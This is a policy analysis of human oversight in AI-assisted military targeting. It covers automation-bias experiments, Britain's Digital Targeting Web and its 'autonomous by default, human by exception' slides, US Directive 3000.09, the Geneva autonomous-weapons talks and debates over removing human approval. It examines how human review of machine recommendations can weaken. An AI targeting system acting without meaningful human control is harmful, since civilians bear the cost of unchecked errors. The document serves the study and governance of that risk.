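The experiment provides less evidence about time pressure than its short time limits suggest. Participants changed their answers on AI advice 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and more heavily obscured pictures, and they always came after the easier ones. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase came from the shorter time. Participants also had no second source to consult, so extra time might not have helped them much.

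Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the public as participants, arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this sort of identification and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. But in their data, participants who got every practice picture right switched their answers on AI advice about 18% of the time, against over 25% for those who got none right, so skilled operators may well be harder to sway. On the other hand, a survey participant risks nothing by disagreeing with a computer, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust theirs and believed a missile was coming.

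Reporting on military users suggests that checking is getting weaker. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to verify or cross-check was eroding. Unless the number of reviewers also grew, each target would get a fifth of the time it had before. Manson's account is journalism rather than a trial, but unlike the survey, it concerns real users.

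### Labels, training and forced delays

A warning label is probably the simplest way to make people check an algorithm's advice. Horowitz and Kahn in effect tested one by telling some participants that the algorithm was still in testing and others that it had undergone extensive testing. Those who read the warning switched their answers on its advice only 1.7 percentage points less often. The warning had more effect on people who had done well during practice, lowering their rate from about 20% to 16%. It apparently helps people who can already judge the picture themselves but does little for others.

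The software could also explain its recommendations. Some DASH 2 tools explained their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this increased battle managers' confidence. But confidence is useful only if it rises more for good recommendations than for bad ones, and a fluent explanation could make officers more likely to approve a bad one. At the conference on the robot swarms, a scientist from a private company objected that requiring explanations would be a "huge limit on AI", and others argued that nobody could keep up with a machine's calculations. But an officer can see that the building in a new photograph is a school without repeating the calculations. The 2021 Scarlet Dragon test suggests that showing analysts where to look, and giving them the image, can help more than explaining the software's reasoning.

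The evidence on training is mixed. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. The lowest scorers switched answers on AI advice 20% of the time, middling scorers 25%, and the highest scorers 16%. A short introductory course might therefore increase automation bias by moving people from the lowest group to the middle one. But among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of consequential switches that were correct rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. The researchers did not train anyone, however, and people who know about AI may differ in other ways, such as education.

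Long experience with one system may help more than general knowledge. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and had worked with its developers to improve it. This shows that users can catch gradual failures, though nobody knows how many they missed. Experience can also make users less wary. In DASH 3, operators who began as sceptics came to trust the tools during the experiment. That trust is reasonable if the tools are good, but training exercises in which the machine is nearly always right give people little practice in rejecting its recommendations.

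Forced delays are the least tested of these remedies in the experiments described here, none of which made people wait before approving. Project Convergence and DASH set out to save time, and Horowitz and Kahn changed the time limit only when they also changed the difficulty of the picture. In principle, a compulsory 2-minute wait would help an officer who can use it to request a new image or call the unit nearest the target, but not one who has only a score to look at and a button to press. A force could require a delay for buildings and exempt incoming missiles.

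Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of a person's share in determining an outcome, based on information theory. Roughly, this share is the proportion of uncertainty about the final action that remains once the software's part is known. For example, software might recommend attacking half of all targets, and an officer might reverse 2% of its recommendations at random. The uncertainty about the outcome is then 1 bit without knowing the recommendation and about 0.14 bits with it, so the officer's share is about 14%. Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when a person performs major functions, and that a policy of keeping people in the loop can therefore be misleading.

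Their study is a mathematical model, not an experiment, and it leaves out time pressure. A careful officer can also have a low share. If the software is always right, a careful officer will always agree with it and so have a share of zero, the same as an officer who approves everything without looking.

A trial with planted errors would distinguish the two. Suppose trained operators review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are deliberately wrong. If they catch 40 of the errors with 10 minutes per recommendation but only 10 with 20 seconds, they approve 10 wrong targets in the first case and 40 in the second. Provided they reject no good targets, overall accuracy would fall only from 99% to 96%, so it would be a poor measure of the damage. The trial could then repeat the 20-second condition with a fresh image, extra training or a compulsory wait. The Air Force may already have some of the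 data, since Henley reports that its researchers recorded operators' performance and workload during DASH 2.

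## Britain's plan for targeting with approval by exception

Britain is designing all the steps of a kill chain together, and its Ministry of Defence has published many of the requirements before finishing the system. These requirements show, earlier than usual, which human steps a military considers too slow and why.

### One network for sensors, deciders and weapons

The Digital Targeting Web is a set of connected digital services meant to link Britain's sensors to the people who choose targets and the weapons that attack them. The ministry announced it in May 2025. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs members of Parliament, divides it into sensors, deciders and effectors. An effector is anything that acts on a decision, such as a gun, a jet or a jammer.

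POST gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a warship detects several drones approaching a British base on an island and destroys some of them. Digital systems send data on the rest to a nearby headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot them down. In the second, a ground radar detects what may be a tank, and the network alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the network picks the best weapon nearby. POST doesn't mention who then gives the order to fire.

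A force could leave that person out of the real system too. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, describes a similar case. A drone investigates something a satellite has detected and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit. According to the paper, such a kill chain could take seconds and would involve no humans. Soldiers might still load and fire the gun, but none of them would have judged the target.

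The British Army's main contribution to the web is Asgard, which the ministry announced in October 2024. *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that opposes such systems, describes Asgard as a communications and decision-making network, not a particular weapon. The army took a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. A reporter at a press briefing described AI-powered fire-control software and "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools".

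In mid-January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop decision software for Asgard over four years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. They include the arms makers Anduril, Helsing and Leonardo as well as Oracle and BT. The contracts come under a framework the ministry published in 2025, which focuses on the "Decide" part of a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting.

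This looks like a direct attempt to speed up the human step, but "Decide" covers more than approval. The framework has separate categories for data integration, storage and computing, so some of the companies may never write software that recommends a target. If their work gets a clear picture to an officer ten minutes sooner, the officer can use those minutes to check it.

### What "by exception" could mean

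In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that slides about the web, released under freedom of information law, describe targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". The slides may be the ones from an industry day in March 2026 that RUSI's researchers cite in their footnotes. Slides can indicate what planners want companies to build, but in Britain permission to fire comes from the rules of engagement and from a targeting directive, which sets out who can take which decisions.

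The phrase alone leaves the person's role unclear. If "targeting" ends when the software proposes a strike, an officer could still approve every shot. If it includes firing, the officer's role depends on which attacks the officer sees.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Software prepares each strike and a person approves it | No attack | In the loop |
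| A person sees every attack coming and can stop it | The attack goes ahead | On the loop |
| A person sees only the cases that the software refers | Referred cases wait, and the rest go ahead | In the loop for referred cases, out of it for the rest |

The last arrangement is the most natural reading of "by exception", because a manager who works by exception deals only with unusual cases. It is also the hardest to describe honestly in one phrase, because a force could point to the referred cases as proof that people make the difficult decisions, even though nobody would supervise most attacks.

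Planners might want approval by exception because it reduces the workload. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who hopes to identify 3,000 targets a day. If a force attacked all of them and spent 5 minutes approving each, it would need 250 hours of work a day, or 32 officers working eight-hour shifts. If the software referred only 5% of the targets to officers, two could do the work. One officer watching all 3,000 around the clock would have 29 seconds for each, so a person could be on the loop but hardly able to use the veto.

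Using 30 fewer officers means that some wrong targets go ahead without anyone looking at them. If 60 of the 3,000 daily targets are wrong and the software refers 48 of those, the other 12 get through each day. Lowering the threshold for referral would catch some of these but would also send more sound targets to the officers. No threshold would catch a mistake that the software makes with confidence. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had classified it as a missile, and such a system would treat a missile as a routine target.

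The Ministry of Defence's public requirements are more cautious than the slides. Its *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which sets out problems for companies to solve, includes "Assume automation; prove trust" as one of its guiding principles. The ministry wants processes designed for machine speed, with records that nobody can alter and "policy-as-code" (rules written so that software can apply them). The system must identify targets automatically and present them to users.

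But the same document requires people to stay in the loop. It describes humans as "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", which, taken literally, would leave the decisions to the machine. The ministry probably meant that the AI should augment human decision making, because in the accompanying scenario human operators validate the AI's output and make sure that it complies with the rules of engagement. But a specification for a targeting system should make clear whether humans or the AI will take the decisions.

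The slides and the challenge book could both be accurate if automation by default applies to collecting data, matching sensors to targets and passing messages, while a person still approves each strike. They conflict if firing is also automated by default.

### What ministers have promised

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry also says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. POST adds that Britain has a policy of meaningful human control and does not currently use lethal weapons that act without human intervention.

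Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls the 2022 wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". It is certainly vague, since an officer who approves one strike is involved, and so is an officer who defines an area in the morning and lets drones hunt in it until dark. There is a reason for flexibility, because a ship's gun and a strike on an apartment block need different procedures, but the phrase would permit almost any procedure that someone was prepared to call appropriate.

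Al Carns, then armed forces minister, discussed possible exceptions to human control over targeting in an interview with the Financial Times in May 2026. According to a summary by the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru, he wanted people involved in choosing targets but thought it should always be possible to remove them. He said there might be exceptional circumstances in which AI could make the choice. Semafor reports that British defence officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets.

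In Carns's version the machine acts alone only in exceptional cases, whereas in the slides it normally acts alone and a human takes part only by exception. Both versions could still lead to the same equipment, because a weapon that can operate without a person in an emergency needs only a new order to do so routinely.

David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is more explicit about the person's new role and expects humans to be on the loop. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could reliably tell civilians from combatants. He now thinks AI could apply moral rules designed by people, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, which relayed his interview with the Guardian. His proposal resembles the ministry's policy-as-code, but it covers the decision to kill, where such rules are much harder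 to write.

Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, later took a more restrained position in a parliamentary answer, after Britain joined a UN consensus in Geneva on preparing an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, he said that humans must remain responsible and accountable for decisions on the use of force, and must be involved in using weapons that detect, select and engage targets.

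Pollard's statement rules out a machine for which nobody is responsible, but not necessarily one that fires without approval. A commander can be responsible for an attack that happened while he was asleep, as a ship's captain is responsible for a collision, even if nobody could have prevented the mistake. Pollard clearly promised human responsibility, but promised human control only to the extent that "involvement" means a person with the information, time and power to refuse.

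The Ministry of Defence has had outside advice on these questions from an ethics panel it set up in 2021. The ministry says the panel has no authority to make decisions. According to the minutes of a December 2025 meeting, the panel's members told the ministry that it could do more to find time for their advice, and suggested meeting more often.

### Speed, volume and rivals

Speed is the reason the ministry gives most prominently. The challenge book argues that Britain must "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess" faster than its adversaries. It sets no target time, so the goal shifts whenever an adversary gets faster. If Britain cuts a decision from 10 minutes to 2 and its rival then reaches 1, Britain still falls short of the goal, even if the targets stay exposed for an hour.

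The number of targets in RUSI's scenario for a war with Russia is a stronger argument. In the scenario, a British brigade tries to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a much larger formation. One such army has 170 drone crews. A full-strength one would also have at least 40 to 45 headquarters or fall-back headquarters deep behind the front, and dozens of air defence systems, each with radars that move and switch on and off. Including vehicles and guns, there could be thousands of possible targets across thousands of square kilometres. A staff used to planning one counter-terrorism strike over several weeks couldn't handle that many with the same procedures.

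Tollast and colleagues nonetheless doubt that removing people would solve the problem. A radio signal may be a decoy, and direction-finding becomes less accurate with distance, so unless the area was empty, staff would want a second sensor to confirm the target. Many units would be competing for the same few drones and satellites. Ammunition is also limited, and a brigade that uses it on drone crews may have none left to strike the railway that supplies them. Automating approval would relieve none of these shortages, and might worsen the shortage of ammunition if weapons were fired before anyone had compared the targets.

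The researchers recommend delegating authority for most strikes in a large war to mid-level or even junior commanders. This keeps a person in the decision, but ministers would have to accept responsibility for mistakes they had no part in. UK Defence Journal calls this the paper's most direct implication for the government. An official told the researchers that damage now appears on social media instantly and brings demands that ministers account for it. Politicians may therefore be reluctant to delegate these decisions to junior commanders, and would probably be no more willing to delegate them to software.

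Ukraine's digital ministry said that DELTA, the country's battlefield software, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, when people still chose nearly all the targets. RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* attributes Ukraine's success more to connecting its systems and data than to AI or automation. If the same is true for Britain, much of the benefit of its targeting web would come from connecting systems and data, which is the least controversial part of it.

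Lost communications are another reason. The challenge book repeatedly assumes that the enemy will jam or destroy parts of the network, and calls for tools that store data locally and send it when the connection returns. Such tools keep a cut-off unit informed without letting a machine fire. But a weapon that needs approval from a distant headquarters would stay idle while the connection was down, whereas one that needs a human only by exception could keep operating. Pollard's reasons for wanting autonomous weapons, as UA.News reports them, include operating in contested areas and reducing the risk to personnel, but not speed.

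Carns's argument was about rivals. Semafor quotes a remark, which Vesti.ru attributes to him, that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Some practitioners similarly told RUSI that legal and ethical safeguards are an unacceptable risk against enemies who ignore them. But such enemies gain an advantage over Britain only in tasks where the human step makes Britain lose engagements it would otherwise win.

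### Whether safeguards can speed things up

The web's core team also has a principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". According to UK Defence Journal, Tollast and colleagues reply that this is a misunderstanding of what safeguards are for. Checks add steps to targeting, so they cannot speed it up.

That is true of a single check compared with no check, but it's less certain for a whole headquarters. Suppose officers handling 100 targets are unsure of the rules in 40 cases and refer each one to a higher headquarters. At 30 minutes each, the referrals take 1,200 minutes. If a clearer rule took 2 minutes per target to apply and left only 10 cases to refer, the total would be 500 minutes. The added check would save time because it would replace 30 of the slower referrals.

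The principle becomes dangerous when a safeguard can't be made faster. Finding out whether a former barracks is now a school may require a new photograph, and the satellite may not pass overhead for hours. A planner who believes that legal checks must never constrain tempo has to go without the photograph rather than wait for it. The researchers' independence could be questioned because the defence companies Leonardo and Thales were among their project's supporters. But RUSI says it kept control of its findings, and criticising the web's principles hardly serves Leonardo, which has a contract to build part of the web.

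### How firm the plan is

The government has committed to delivering a first working version of the web in 2026 and the full web in 2027. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that the latest defence investment plan allots £1.8 billion to it, up from the £1 billion announced in 2025. The funding and schedule firmly commit the government to building the web, but not to a particular role for the human in it.

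Delivery is less certain. POST warns that the web's underlying digital infrastructure is behind schedule, and RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* criticised the initiative in 2025 for having few measures by which to judge its results. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* found that the initiative had progressed significantly by November 2026 but that gaps remained. Britain has also had a new prime minister and two changes of defence secretary since Carns gave his interview.

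Officials don't agree on how much the web will change. One senior policymaker told RUSI that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. That may be true of the policy, but the equipment could make it much easier to depart from the policy later. RUSI recommends testing the web in exercises at a realistic scale. If the ministry recorded how long each target waited for data, a second sensor, approval and a weapon, it would learn whether approval was the bottleneck before deciding which targets could be attacked without it.

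## Rules that require a human part in the decision

If tests of Britain's targeting web show that human approval is the slowest step, planners will have a reason to remove it. Rules that require a person to take part in the decision matter most when keeping that person slows the attack. Existing and proposed rules differ widely in what they require the person to do.

### What the American directive demands

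The best-known rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive's central clause requires designs that let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That clause governs how a weapon is built. It doesn't require anyone to approve each shot, watch the weapon or spend a minimum time on a decision, and it doesn't specify what level of judgement is appropriate. A gun that fires by itself can comply if the officer who switches it on understands what it will do.

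Other clauses are more concrete. Weapons must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The controls must show trained operators what the system will do and let them switch its functions on and off. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. A jammed drone can't receive instructions, so it should stop when it reaches those limits. But the commander sets the limits, and the directive gives no maximum time or area.

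The directive's firmest requirement for a human decision applies long before any attack. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially, or if a modification makes an existing weapon autonomous. The new review makes it harder to automate the decision to fire through a software update.

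Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- supervised weapons that protect staffed bases or crewed craft from "time-critical or saturation attacks"
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed craft on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

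The second exemption allows automation where the argument for it is strongest, in time-critical attacks that leave a person too few seconds to respond and saturation attacks that bring too many targets for a person to handle. The weapon may select only equipment as its target, and an operator must supervise it. The third exemption goes further because it covers the defence of uncrewed ships, where no crew's lives are at stake. Removing a ship's crew can therefore make it easier to give the ship a gun that fires by itself.

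The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines or systems that are not weapons. Maven presumably belongs to the last group, since it proposes targets but doesn't fire on them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that selects targets. That could subject Maven to the directive's requirement that the relevant staff be able to audit data sources. Such an audit might have caught the outdated entry for the school in Minab.

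On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year, CSIS reports. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, so the clauses above come from the 2023 edition and may since have been replaced. A week after the memorandum, US senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise human judgement (Gallego 2026).

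The order shows that a directive can do little to restrain the government that issues it, because that government can rewrite it within months. Congress could pass a statute, which would be harder to change. A Senate panel had approved rules by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval doesn't make them law. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting guide calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them, Bloomberg News found.

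### How "meaningful" left the text

The international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2013 the treaty's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts then took over the discussions.

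Campaigners wanted the talks to lead to a requirement for "meaningful human control", because "meaningful" rules out having a person who only presses a button. Governments gradually adopted other terms.

From 2024 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. By December 2025 the group's *Rolling Text* (2025) referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which resembles the British phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that during 2025 the chair had asked whether that wording would let people exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. At least one delegation still wanted to ban systems that don't allow meaningful human control, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

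Paragraph 36 of the draft that went to the final session called for a "responsible chain of command" so that a human could assess whether an attack was legal. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), valued its practical measures. The ICRC also supported a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires.

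The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after late changes. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* gives the best account of those changes, though it is an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, not an official record. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice.

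The agreed term is "control and human judgment". In the earlier word order, "human" described both nouns, but now it clearly describes only "judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy noted that people may exercise it directly or indirectly. Indirect control could include setting a weapon's limits hours before it fires.

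Turkey gave a narrower reading on the experts' last day, according to a United Nations transcript. It said that the text's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control, and that the text allows autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand. Other governments may read the text more strictly, but a state that wanted to leave individual shots to a machine could still cite it.

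The group's description of the weapons themselves may be more useful. The chair explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so a weapon's purpose and main function don't matter. A drone like Anduril's Altius, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, would seem to fall within the Geneva description even when an operator approves every attack. The American exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, by contrast, depends on whether an autonomous mode is intended. If a future rule used the Geneva description, governments would find it harder to avoid the rule by promising not to use a feature.

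The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that people have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If people choose only a type of target and the machine decides which objects to attack, the weapon fits the description. This distinction is close to the one in the American directive, and neither resolves the problem of a formation that scatters after someone has chosen it.

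### The November compromise

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. The conference president said some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

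Russia, which led the opposition, told the September meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepted that human control is important for complying with the law but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. Under this position, any government could call its own practice human control, even if a person chose only the area where a drone searches for targets.

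The United States praised the experts' agreement on control and human judgement and asked for several more years of technical work. It also suggested that states voluntarily describe how they apply the law. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, reports that the United States and Russia both opposed a binding agreement. Diplomats said the Americans looked for a compromise, while Russia deliberately obstructed the talks.

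Far more states support a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. About 100 countries backed binding rules at the conference, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. The totals differ partly because an "instrument" need not be binding.

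Austria argued that another mandate for discussion alone would not settle the remaining issues. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. If the bottleneck claim is right, each year of delay gives armed forces more time to build their procedures around weapons that a treaty might later restrict.

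The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, while a house or a bridge becomes a target only because of how someone uses it. The rule would prohibit using these weapons against a civilian filling station like the one the Molniya drone was sent to in Zaporizhzhia. It would not prevent every error, since software can mistake a tractor for a tank.

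The convention can adopt a decision only if all 128 members accept it. If each member independently had even a 1% chance of objecting to a text, at least one would object about 72% of the time. Antena 3 notes that the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years. The states that banned cluster munitions in 2008 did so through a separate process.

A separate treaty could be stricter but would bind only the countries that joined it. South Korea told the September meeting that the major states had to take part, and South Africa and India also warned against parallel talks. If fear of a faster rival drives automation, a treaty without Russia or the United States would leave much of that fear in place. It could still stop weapons that its members don't need in order to keep up with a rival, such as drones for hunting people in a civil war.

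### Limits set by a supplier

A company can also limit how its software is used, for instance by forbidding weapons to fire without human approval. But Claude was still used in the campaign in Iran despite Anthropic's dispute with the US government over the model.

A government can rewrite its own directive, but it needs a supplier's agreement to change the supplier's terms. If the supplier refuses, the government can buy from someone else. The supplier may then lose business to a competitor without changing what the armed force does. A refusal is more effective if rival products are much worse or if replacing the software would take months.

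Limits on large language models also don't cover weapons that work without one. The tracking software on an attack drone runs on a small onboard computer, and anyone might build a module like the Molniya's into a machine.

### Hammes and Ramos

In *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (Atlantic Council, 2023), T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, argues against requiring a human step. He points out that people design, program, position and activate even autonomous weapons. He calls older weapons of this kind, such as mines, "human starts the loop" weapons. If such a weapon kills civilians, investigators can question the person who used it and the commander who gave the order, as they would after any attack.

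Hammes thinks it was right to refuse autonomous weapons during the long American campaign of drone strikes on individuals, when analysts had days or weeks to work and senior officers could consult lawyers. He argues that the war in Ukraine changed this, because jamming makes a pilot's radio link a weakness and an army can't find enough pilots to fly thousands of drones at once. In his view, refusing autonomy under these conditions would mean losing soldiers and civilians, and perhaps the war.

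His reasons are mostly lost communications and scarce operators, and the evidence from Ukraine supports these better than it supports a need for faster decisions. But they justify less than he claims, because a fibre-optic cable can protect a link and terminal guidance can complete an attack after a pilot has chosen the target. His account of responsibility is also incomplete. Investigators may be able to identify who launched a drone, but it is hard to blame that person for an attack nobody could have foreseen.

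Hammes expects treaties to fail, citing a medieval papal ban on crossbows and the naval treaty that followed the First World War. In his view, military need has always overcome limits on weapons that give a decisive advantage. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted better, perhaps because they give no such advantage. If so, his argument implies that rules on autonomy can last only where autonomy doesn't win battles.

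In August 2009 Ray Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that AI might have detected contradictions in those reports, but he opposes letting it make the decision.

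Ramos had experienced soldiers, good communications and air support and still got it wrong, so his story doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes than machines. His better argument is about what a soldier has to decide. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier judges which from the child's behaviour and the situation. Ramos thinks software that compares pixels with learned patterns can't do this, even with more data.

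That is a claim about all future software, and one platoon leader's experience can't establish it. But an army can be cautious without settling the question. It only needs to ask for evidence that a particular weapon can tell the difference in a real street, which a test on open ground wouldn't provide.

Ramos and Hammes agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in orderly airspace. Hammes would keep people in charge of a slow hunt for one man. They disagree about a large land war, in which thousands of drones search ground that may also contain civilians.

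### Which rules survive a faster rival

The table compares four kinds of rule by how many engagements a side with a faster rival would lose by following each one, and by how easily a force could obey the rule without giving a person much control.

| Rule | Cost against a faster rival | How a force could weaken it | What outsiders might check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every shot | High for incoming missiles and jammed drones, low for buildings | Approve in seconds, or approve a large group at once | Little without the force's records |
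| Limits on target, place and duration | Low, since the weapon doesn't wait | Widen the limits | Where attacks happen, what the software looks for |
| Minimum review time | High for fleeting targets, low for fixed ones | Wait without checking, or call more targets urgent | Recorded times, if the force shares them |
| Ban on targeting people | Low in missile defence, higher where drones hunt infantry | Target the vehicles people use | Target types in captured software |

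Requiring a human to approve every shot is the clearest rule, but speed and jamming put the most direct pressure on it. An exception for missile defence would relieve much of the pressure from speed, but not the pressure from jamming. Gaza and Iran raised a different problem, which is that the rule can remain formally in force while people spend less time on each approval.

Limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration don't slow it down, so they are the rules most likely to last when a rival is faster. Their value depends on how tight they are. Suppose civilian trucks that resemble military ones enter an area at a rate of one per 10 square kilometres each hour. A drone that watches 10 square kilometres for half an hour sees 0.5 of them on average, while one that watches 100 square kilometres for three hours sees 30. If the software attacks one in 50 by mistake, the expected number of wrong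 attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.6 per mission.

Commanders under pressure would probably comply with such a rule but widen the limits, since a larger area offers more military targets too. A treaty could set a maximum size, but the same maximum would hardly suit both an empty sea and a town. The treaty could instead require commanders to record, before launch, their estimate of how many civilians will pass through the area.

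A minimum review time doesn't prevent a force from hitting a target that stays put, but it can let a briefly exposed one escape. If targets stay exposed for 10 minutes on average and are equally likely to disappear in any given minute, a compulsory 2-minute wait would make the force miss 18% of those it would otherwise have hit, and a 10-minute wait would make it miss 63%. The rule would therefore need exceptions for urgent attacks, and a commander who is falling behind would have a reason to call more attacks urgent. The rule would suit attacks on buildings better, particularly if the officer had to look at a recent image during the wait.

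A ban on automated targeting of people would still let ships and bases stop missiles at machine speed. It would also let soldiers in a trench use automatic defences against an incoming drone, because the target is the drone. It would restrict an army most where jamming is heavy and pilots are scarce, because the army could not send autonomous drones to search for infantry. A drone could still attack a truck and kill its driver, so the ban would need to be combined with limits on where and for how long autonomous weapons can operate.

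A force could use different rules for different tasks. It might require human approval for attacks on buildings and individuals, set narrow limits on automatic defences, and forbid drones with no link to an operator from searching for people. This would keep automation for tasks that must be done within seconds, but the force would miss some targets on land that appear only briefly.

### Checking compliance

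In the repeated game described earlier, restraint depended on how soon a rival would notice cheating, which is hard to detect from a weapon's appearance. A missing antenna suggests that a drone chooses its own targets, but a drone with an antenna may do so too.

An armed force could record every proposal, approval and shot in a form that nobody can alter. Inspectors could then check whether each shot was approved and how long the officer took to decide, but not how carefully the officer considered the proposal. Governments are unlikely to share these records during a war because the records reveal targets and tactics. They might let a court, a parliamentary committee or an inspector from a neutral country examine a sample later.

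Captured weapons provide evidence without the owner's cooperation. Investigators could read the list of object types in the Molniya's unencrypted code. If that list had included people, it would have been strong evidence against a state that had accepted a ban. If 5% of a rival's drones carried a forbidden list, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But wreckage is not a random sample, and a maker can encrypt the software or have it erase itself.

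Inspecting software before a war would give earlier warning, but Turkey said the experts' report must not require states to share source code or training data. Even with access, an inspector would learn only what the software did that day, because an update could change its list of targets overnight. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges, which India also favours. These would show which rules each government claims to follow and could reduce mistaken fears about a rival, but they wouldn't reveal whether a government was lying.
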